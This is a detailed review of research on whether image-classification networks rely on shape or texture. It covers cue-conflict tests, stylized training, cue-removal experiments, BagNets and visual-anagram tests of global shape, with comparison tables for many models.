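People chose the shape category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The four standard networks mostly chose texture: AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", although it had correctly labelled the original photograph as a tabby cat.

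GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) has detectors for curves and object boundaries, but more than two-thirds of its counted answers matched the texture. Wide receptive fields don't guarantee a shape preference either. ResNet-50's late units have much wider receptive fields than AlexNet's, yet its share of answers matching the shape was about half as large. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of receptive fields.

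Several controls supported the main result. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also relied more on texture than on shape, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. A second group of people, told to ignore texture, gave nearly the same answers as the first. A third group, told to ignore shape, still showed a shape bias of roughly 70%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024).

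The strength of the networks' texture preference depended on how the images were made. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers found these results harder to interpret because the cut-outs separate shape and texture less cleanly.

### Training on stylized images

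In the second half of the study, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to prefer shape. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, kept its label, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer helped to identify it. They used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a network couldn't score well just by adapting to one method.

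Repainting the pictures removed much of the local information. Even after training on the repainted pictures, the BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five predictions only 10% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79%.

Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% without changing its layers, their order, or their receptive fields. The small-to-large order across layers therefore can't by itself explain the texture preference. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference came from the training data. If textures are enough to identify most ImageNet pictures, a network can do well in training without learning much else.

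The effects on accuracy and robustness were more mixed:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Correct first guess on ImageNet | Object-detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and had a slightly higher average error on corrupted ones, although the paper's full title credits shape bias with improving accuracy and robustness. The improvements came in networks trained on both kinds of image. These networks trained on twice as many pictures, and the last had an extra round of training, so a stronger shape preference isn't the only possible explanation for the improvements.

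Training on stylized images alone helped with some distortions. Error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 on images with random grainy noise, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 on out-of-focus images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

Later work casts more doubt on whether shape bias is generally beneficial. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among the networks not trained to resist adversarial perturbations, shape bias correlated with better recognition of sketches and other artistic renderings, but not with better results on corrupted images. These findings are only correlations, but they make it hard to treat shape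 bias as a general measure of a network's quality.

### Scores since 2018

Later studies also found a low shape bias in the standard ResNet-50. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured a texture preference of 77% on the same test, which is a shape bias of 23%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reported a shape bias of 34% for a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of images organised around everyday categories. *The Shape of Events* also found that an ordinary ResNet-34 relied mainly on texture.

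Vision transformers, networks trained with CLIP, and vision-language models score higher. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets distant patches exchange information directly, without passing it through many small filters. CLIP trains a network to match pictures with their captions. A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture.

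| Model | Type | Shape bias | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Convolutional | 22–23% | Gavrikov and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ecoset | Convolutional | 34% | Lu and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | Convolutional | 21% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Transformer | 45% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | Transformer | 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
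| Models from 2023 and early 2024 | Vision-language | 48–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

Neither training on captions nor the transformer design fully explains the higher scores. The convolutional ResNet-50 scored about the same with CLIP's caption training as with ordinary labels. And a CLIP transformer's score fell from 60% to 32% after further training on ImageNet, though its design hadn't changed. Perhaps a preference for shape requires both a network that can easily combine information from distant parts of an image and training that rewards doing so.

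Results for newer transformers are mixed. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all three transformers they tested from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, but no consistent preference across three from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Lu and colleagues compared a range of networks, including large vision-language models, and found that only those given child-like training came close to human scores.

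Two other studies found that training affects how much a network follows shape or texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks mostly followed texture on a small set of conflicting images, and adding language to their training made them follow shape more. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, follow shape much more than conventional convolutional networks do. The balance between shape and texture also varied considerably from one object to another.

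### A preference, not an inability

The test shows a network images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and records which of the two its answer matches. A network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin may still have detected the cat's shape.

Vision-language models illustrate the difference because their preference for shape or texture can change without retraining. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of one such model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% by rewording the question, with little effect on how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. The model must therefore have had access to both cues in at least some images. Changing the images had a larger effect. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, another vision-language model, adding noise raised the shape bias to as much as 89.5%, while cutting the images into small patches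 and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%. Noise obscures texture and shuffling destroys shape, so a high or low score can simply mean that one cue has become harder to use.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%, and argue that many of the test images show one cue more clearly than the other. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but barely improved how well networks recognised objects from the arrangement of their parts. The rise from 22% to 81% is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50 stopped preferring texture, but weaker evidence that it learned to recognise whole shapes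 as people do.

### Why frequency does not settle which cue wins

Shape and texture can each be coarse or fine, so the test does not simply compare coarse shape with fine texture. Style transfer usually matches texture statistics in several layers of a network, so it copies patterns at several scales. Someone who answers "cat" could be relying on coarse information, fine information or both.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias and the use of low frequencies in the same networks. To measure the use of low frequencies, they removed high frequencies at four cutoffs and divided each network's accuracy on the blurred pictures by its accuracy on sharp ones. The two measures had a correlation of 0.66, so networks that coped better with blur tended to favour shape. But the network trained on stylized images, which had a shape bias of 81%, kept only 56% of its accuracy on blurred pictures, while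 the standard network, with a shape bias of 21%, kept 63%. The network trained on stylized images also had a high error on out-of-focus images, which agrees with this result.

A similar mismatch appeared when Gavrikov and colleagues showed the two vision-language models above hybrid images, which combine a coarse picture with a conflicting fine one. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a higher shape bias than LLaVA-NeXT 7B (68% compared with 59%), but its answers matched the coarse picture less often (34.5% of counted answers compared with 52.4%).

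More recent models also use frequencies differently from people. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open vision-language models on hybrids with a lower cutoff. People followed the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61%. Some models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, favoured the fine picture. The human figure may partly reflect viewing conditions, since a small image or a distant screen makes fine detail harder to see.

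Lu and colleagues found that strong low-frequency components mostly preserve an object's global structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Two images can therefore contain the same range of low frequencies but differ in how much shape those frequencies convey.

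## Tests that remove or isolate a cue

In an ordinary photograph, unlike a conflict image, shape and texture agree, and a network may need both cues, or either one may be enough. Researchers have therefore removed one cue from photographs or shown one cue by itself. One such study concluded that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts that fit inside a small patch. A 2026 reply used a similar method and concluded that they depend more on texture.

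### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

These experiments measure three different properties:

- **Preference** is which cue decides the answer when shape and texture conflict. Shape bias is a measure of preference.
- **Reliance** is how much accuracy a network loses when researchers remove a cue.
- **Sensitivity** is how well a network recognises objects from one cue alone.

Suppose a network can recognise 90% of cats from their fur alone and 90% from their outline alone. It is highly sensitive to both cues, but it relies little on either, because removing one lowers its accuracy only slightly. If it also classifies by fur whenever fur and outline disagree, its shape bias is 0%. All three results are correct, and none can be worked out from the other two.

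### Three objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the 2018 experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They made three objections:

1. The texture cue contained more than texture. Style transfer also copied colours, contours and parts of silhouettes from the texture picture.
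2. The texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture class had a larger area in its favour.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape when they were unsure.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already tested the second objection in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They took the 2018 images and faded the texture around each object to white in steps. They based their scoring on experiments in which young children see an object with a made-up name and decide whether an object of the same shape or one of the same texture shares that name. For a network, they compared the values the pictures produced in its second-to-last layer and counted the picture more similar to the first as its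 choice. With the background texture at full strength, a standard ResNet-50 chose the matching shape in only 2% of trials. On a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture.

The matching shapes had identical outlines in the same position, which made the task easier. Even an untrained ResNet-50 mostly chose shape, perhaps because the pixels overlapped. But the trained networks still favoured shape after the researchers moved and resized the objects, and scoring by class labels gave a similar pattern. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. The background therefore explains much of ResNet-50's texture preference in the original images, but the result also depends on the objects and their size.

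The best evidence for the first objection comes from a study in which Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If people often can't tell what the texture is, they have a reason to answer by shape that has nothing to do with the icons.

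It remains unclear how the icons affected people's answers in the 2018 test. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their experiment had no conflict images, so it can't show how people would have answered the 2018 test without icons.

### Network textures and human textures

Style transfer defines texture by sums calculated from a network's own feature maps, so it may produce textures that suit networks better than people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined how well these sums match human categories of texture.

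They calculated the sums for 5,640 pictures in 47 classes that came from human judgements, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "scaly". They did this with 12 convolutional networks, at five depths in each. A program then sorted the pictures into 47 clusters without using the class names. The researchers measured the match by mutual information, which is how much a picture's cluster $y$ reduces uncertainty about its class $x$:

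$$MI = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A perfect match between the clusters and the classes would give $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits, and no relationship would give 0. The best result was about 2.7 bits. Networks that better matched brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did not represent textures in a more human-like way, though 12 networks may be too few to detect a modest relationship.

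The networks may still contain the missing half of the information. A picture can be both striped and scaly, but the clustering program had to put it in one group. Adding up pairs of features also discards information that a network could use. But the result fits the low agreement between Kim's raters. The "texture" in a conflict image is a statistical summary that only partly corresponds to what people call texture.

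### Removing shape, texture or colour

Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories. They defined shape as contours and spatial arrangement, for whole objects or their parts. Texture meant repeating patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. They made four altered versions of each photograph:

- **Without global shape:** they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the patches, each about 75 pixels wide.
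- **Without local shape:** they did the same with a 6×6 grid, so each patch was about 37 pixels wide.
- **With less texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but preserves most strong edges, because pixels on the far side of an edge count for little.
- **Without colour:** they converted the picture to grayscale.

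Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The timing followed the 2018 experiment, but people could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network assigned more than half of the total probability to the right category.

The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With less texture | Without colour |
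|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 was about as accurate with texture reduced as with global shape removed, but it lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when the patches were small. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape. Newer training methods, which run longer and alter the training images more heavily, reduced that reliance without changing the network's basic design. But EfficientNet, also trained with a modern method, kept only 24% of its accuracy, so such training doesn't always help.

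The name "without local shape" is slightly misleading, because a 37-pixel patch can still contain an eye or part of a wheel, and shuffling small patches also destroys global shape. The network loses every arrangement wider than a patch. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard network only counts small pieces of texture. Such a network should lose little accuracy when the pieces move, unless the cuts between them reduce it.

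### What a drop in accuracy can mean

The cuts do cause trouble. Shuffling puts unrelated patches side by side and creates straight edges that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8×8 grid, the networks kept these shares of their accuracy:

| Network | Grid lines only | Shuffled patches |
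|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design | 91% | 35% |

For the standard ResNet-50, grid lines alone caused about half of the loss. Some of that may come from real damage to shape, because the lines also interrupt the object's contours. The researchers checked whether shuffling preserves texture, but their measure of fine detail was capped at 100% of the original amount, so it couldn't detect the false edges.

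Shuffled pictures are also unlike the photographs in a standard training set. The newer ResNet-50's training was more relevant, because it included pictures with rectangles pasted in from other pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test pictures could affect their results. But training on pasted edges doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, because the grid lines alone hurt both versions of ResNet-50 equally.

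The choice of photographs may also matter, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such pictures probably contain several clear cues, so a network can lose one and still recognise the object. When the researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with less texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, so the ranking doesn't depend on the selected photographs. But reducing texture lowered accuracy by 38%, compared with 20% before. Part of the increase could come from the harder task, since many ImageNet classes are similar breeds or species.

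The most serious difficulty is that the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in the photographs, while shuffling on a 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape. The larger loss of accuracy after shuffling may simply be due to the larger change to the photographs.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that the measures of shape and texture are not on a common scale, and that neither tracks how recognisable an object is. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers its shape score, but the object looks the same.

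Their alternative estimates how much an alteration mixes up the categories, without using the networks under test. They described each of 800 pictures by the strength of its detail at several scales in 21 regions. A statistical method then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. If $S_B$ is the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread within categories, then the separation is $J = S_B/S_W$, and the damage done by an alteration is

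$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring reduces $J$ from 2.0 to 1.5, for instance, the damage is 0.25. The researchers could then compare a texture-reducing alteration with a shape-reducing one at the same level of damage. They blurred the pictures to reduce texture and smoothly warped them to reduce shape. Smooth warping avoids the false edges that shuffling creates.

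At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's conclusion.

The new alterations probably account for much of the difference between the studies, and matching the damage may not have reversed the result. At a single unmatched setting of each alteration, four of the five networks already did worse with blur than with warping; ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. Warping bends an outline but keeps neighbouring parts together, whereas shuffling separates them. Blur softens both contours and surfaces, unlike a bilateral filter, which spares most contours. A large loss of accuracy under blur therefore shows that a network relies on fine detail, which may be fur or the thin lines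 of a face.

The damage scale may also overstate the damage. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 clean pictures that they used as its baseline, with up to 512 combined measurements for each picture. With so many measurements, the clean categories probably look more separate than they would in new pictures, which may account for some of the apparent damage. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and pictures they tested.

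### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues criticise the scoring of the conflict test as well as its images. Because shape bias is a ratio, a network that correctly classifies 8% of the shapes can get the same score as one that correctly classifies 80%.

They also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, and about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. Limiting the labels raised the figures to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The networks named the texture more often in both cases, so the limit did not create that preference, but it did hide how rarely they recognised either the shape or the texture.

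Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Kim and colleagues defined shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, including outlines and distinctive parts, and texture as a pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes. To isolate shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black. To isolate texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, and agreement between raters was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

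The score for each cue depends on how high the right label comes in a network's ranking of all its labels. If $r_i$ is the rank of the right label for picture $i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network that, for three pictures, ranks the right label first, second and fourth respectively scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. The table compares ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training.

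| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on conflict images | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A newer recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Against large adversarial perturbations | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The standard network was about equally sensitive to shape and texture. The newer training recipe made it much better at recognising contours but hardly changed its shape bias. Training against large adversarial perturbations more than tripled its shape bias but made it worse at recognising both shape and texture. A change in shape bias therefore does not reliably indicate a change in how well a network recognises shape.

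Receptive field size also seemed to matter more here than in the conflict test. Across convolutional networks of different designs, those with wider receptive fields were more sensitive to shape, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, while ResNet-152 scored 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture. This gives some support to the idea that a network's layers affect its use of shape, but through the area they cover rather than a coarse-to-fine order. Networks with wider receptive fields also tend to be deeper and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that receptive field size is the cause.

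The shapes and textures in REFINED-BIAS come from different classes, so equal scores for hourglass contours and strawberry skin don't prove that the two cues matter equally in one photograph. White lines on black are also unlike the photographs a network is trained on. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether training intended to promote shape raised its shape score. That assumes the training worked, and checking whether it did is one purpose of such a test.

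### What survives of the claim of texture bias

The evidence supports the narrow form of the claim, that standard convolutional networks classify the 2018 images by texture more often than by shape, even when every label is available. Part of this texture bias comes from the background and from textures that people find hard to recognise.

The claim that these networks depend mainly on texture in ordinary photographs has much less support. The results change with how researchers remove each cue, and trying to damage both cues equally has not settled the question. The networks can use shape, at least local shape. Even a standard ResNet-50 is substantially sensitive to contours, but a contour drawing contains both the outline and its parts, so it doesn't show which of them the network used.

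In Burgert's experiment, the standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did from every alteration, including the removal of colour. This suggests that the clearest difference between people and standard networks is that people can recognise an object when any one of these cues is missing or badly damaged. The CLIP transformer came close to people in every condition.

Reliance on texture also varies with the images a network learns from. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. The networks for everyday photographs relied most on local shape. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which can be important for diagnosis. The networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating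 patterns from above. All these networks have the same architecture, so the differences must come from what they learned.

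## Silhouettes, scrambled parts and the difference between local and global shape

A network that recognises a contour drawing may have used the whole outline or just a few of its parts. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to shape features that matter in human and primate vision. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated the outline from its parts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

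### Objects without their usual surfaces

Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They used pictures that kept an object's outline but replaced or removed its surface. People could easily name the objects. The table shows how often VGG-19, the better of the two networks, gave the label that matched the shape.

| Pictures | Number | Correct first choice | Correct label in top five |
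|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

The textured silhouettes resemble the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, except that the texture covers only the object. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the group that tested the silhouettes, states that the networks classified them by texture. The original counts don't quite support that, because VGG-19's first choice matched the texture for only 4 of the 40 objects. Its first choice usually matched neither cue. For example, it labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur a hatchet. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two relevant labels, the texture label scored higher for 23 objects and the shape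 label for 17. The shape label scored higher for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

The figurines and outlines are weaker evidence. The glass figurines have misleading reflections, and the outlines look unlike the photographs that make up most of ImageNet. VGG-19 put "envelope" among its top five labels for 19 of the 40 outlines, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

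The network did best on black silhouettes, so it could use some information from contours. But colour also affected its answers. The number correct fell from 20 to 7 when the silhouettes were white on black, and the network returned the label "fire engine" for a red cannon.

One silhouette showed a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight segments. People still saw a bear, but VGG-19's top labels included "warplane" and "studio couch". A warplane's overall shape is nothing like a bear's, but it also has straight edges. From errors like this, Baker and colleagues proposed that networks recognise short stretches of contour and ignore how they fit together. This would also explain the better results for man-made objects. The claw of a hammer is distinctive by itself, while many animals have similar contours up close and differ mainly in their proportions.

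### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

To test the proposal, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. They made one set of pictures by rearranging the parts of each object, which destroyed its overall shape but kept most of its local edges. In another set, they kept the overall shape but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each set.

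| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, unlimited time | VGG-19, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edges | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

The network's successes and failures were the reverse of people's. Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks can use relations between neighbouring edges, such as a corner or a particular curve, but have "no access to global object shapes".

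That is a strong conclusion to draw from six silhouettes. On average, VGG-19 gave the right label 2.3 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones, so rearranging the parts did have an effect. A sawtooth edge also adds a misleading local cue as well as removing a useful one, and VGG-19 often labeled the sawtooth silhouettes as poodles or other shaggy dogs. A network with some sensitivity to the outline could still fail this test if the fur-like edge influenced its answer more.

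The response format also differed, since people could write down anything but the network had to choose among its 1,000 labels. All the people remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their category. Still, the large contrast between the two conditions is hard to explain if VGG-19 relied mainly on the whole outline.

### What BagNets show about ordinary networks

BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that use only small image patches, show how a network can classify photographs accurately while ignoring how parts fit together. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the usual 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position and so do not widen the image area each unit covers. Even units in the last convolutional layer cover only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33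 pixels, depending on the version.

A BagNet computes a list of features $f(x_p)$ for each patch $p$. It multiplies them by a set of weights $w_c$ to get that patch's evidence for class $c$, then averages over all $N$ patches:

$$\text{evidence}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

A network that averages evidence across image patches gives the same output however the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

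With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet had the right label in its top five 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. Patches this small are enough because photographs contain many small details that indicate the class. BagNets often identify a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people like to hold the fish up for the camera. They detect flamingos by their beaks. A beak is a shape, so BagNets aren't purely texture classifiers, but they can't use any shape larger than a patch.

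The BagNets' accuracy doesn't show how ordinary networks work, so Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks by covering several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effect of covering all the patches equals the sum of the effects of covering each one. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, in which distant parts of the image interacted more.

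VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on pictures scrambled into textures. But the scrambling method preserves the network's own feature statistics, and it doesn't work for ResNets. VGG networks therefore seem unusually similar to BagNets. Baker's most striking results came from a VGG network, so they may overstate how local the deeper networks are.

### Moving features instead of pixels

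Cutting up a picture, as in the patch-shuffling tests, damages the parts and creates false edges. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by leaving the picture intact and moving features around inside the network:

1. They trained a base network with a limited receptive field, from 11 to 95 pixels wide, and froze its weights.
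2. They passed its feature maps to a follow-up network that could combine features from the whole image, and trained that network to classify the pictures.
3. In some versions, they shuffled the positions of the features before the follow-up network received them.

The experiments used three datasets: ImageNet, a set of animal photographs, and a set of about 75,000 hand-drawn sketches, which have contours but no texture. On sketches, adding the follow-up network greatly improved base networks with small receptive fields. A follow-up network with only 1×1 filters, which can't combine information from different positions, helped only slightly, so the improvement didn't come mainly from the extra layers. Shuffling the features during training reduced the improvement for sketches and removed it for photographs.

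Convolutional networks can therefore learn how separate features are arranged, and they do so most when texture is missing. Baker and colleagues had suspected that even special training wouldn't enable such networks to classify by global shape alone. They may still be right, but the results with sketches show that a network's sensitivity to arrangement depends partly on its training pictures.

The importance of spatial arrangement also varied between ImageNet classes. When the researchers shuffled the features of an 11-pixel base network during testing, some classes kept 91% of their original score and others kept only 5%. Zebras and brain coral were among the least affected and water towers and horse carts among the most, which makes sense because the parts of a water tower or horse cart also appear in many other things. A single texture-bias score for a network averages over these differences.

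The networks learned arrangements only up to a limited scale. Even for sketches, accuracy rose little once the base network's receptive field was wider than 47 pixels, an area of less than 5% of the image. Farahat and colleagues also cropped each picture repeatedly to find the smallest piece that a network still classified correctly. Networks with wider receptive fields could classify smaller pieces. A network whose receptive field covers a whole horse's head can learn it as one reliable feature, while a network limited to 11 pixels has to combine many weak clues from a larger area.

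The researchers found no evidence that any of the networks used the shape of a whole object. They suggest that features of intermediate size are the most useful. A short edge appears in almost everything, and a complete outline changes whenever an animal moves, but a head is distinctive and fairly constant. People can also recognise familiar objects from small pieces. The results therefore show that the networks could classify these pictures without whole outlines, but not that they are unable to represent whole outlines.

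### The same pieces, two animals

A more direct test of global shape keeps every part the same and changes only the arrangement, with both arrangements showing a real object. Doshi and colleagues built such a test from visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They made the images with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model predicted what to remove to make the canvas look more like a wolf. The researchers then rearranged the canvas and had the model predict what to remove to make it look more like an elephant. They moved this second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first:

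$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}} + \Pi^{-1}(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. After many steps, the picture can be seen as either animal. All the images look like black paint on a grey background, so the animal can't be identified from its surface.

The test has nine animals and 72 pairs. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would give 1 in 81, or 1.2%. A model that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both images in a pair and score zero, even if that answer was always right for one of them. This makes the score much harder to raise by accident than shape bias is.

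Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

| Model | Design | Trained with | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNets, 9 to 33 pixels | Convolutional | Labels | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Labels | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Images alone | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Captions | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer | Captions | 78% |

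The best models scored nearly as well as people, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%), so ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal the difference between them on this test. The BagNets' low scores also rule out the shortcut of recognising the animal from small details where two pieces meet. The models ranked almost the same on a set of 1,440 new pairs (correlation 0.99).

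*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels as failing the test. That is slightly too harsh for ResNet-50, which solved 12 of the 72 pairs, while guessing would solve about one.

The table can't separate the effects of design and training, because all the models trained with captions or with DINOv2's method were transformers. Both probably matter. ViT-B/16, a transformer, did badly when trained on ordinary labels, but versions that encode where patches lie relative to one another scored between 39% and 53%, though they were also trained on labels. DINOv2's training teaches it to give a small crop of a picture the same description as a larger crop, which may reward it for relating parts to wholes.

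### Where the parts come together

Tests inside the models support the idea that high scores depend on combining information over a distance. Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2-B/14, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, one layer at a time. When each patch could receive information only from patches up to two steps away, the configural shape score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they blocked only the nearby patches, the score hardly changed. The remaining patches were at least three steps, or 42 pixels, away, so the test shows that the model needs information from beyond each patch's immediate surroundings, but not that it needs the whole object at once.

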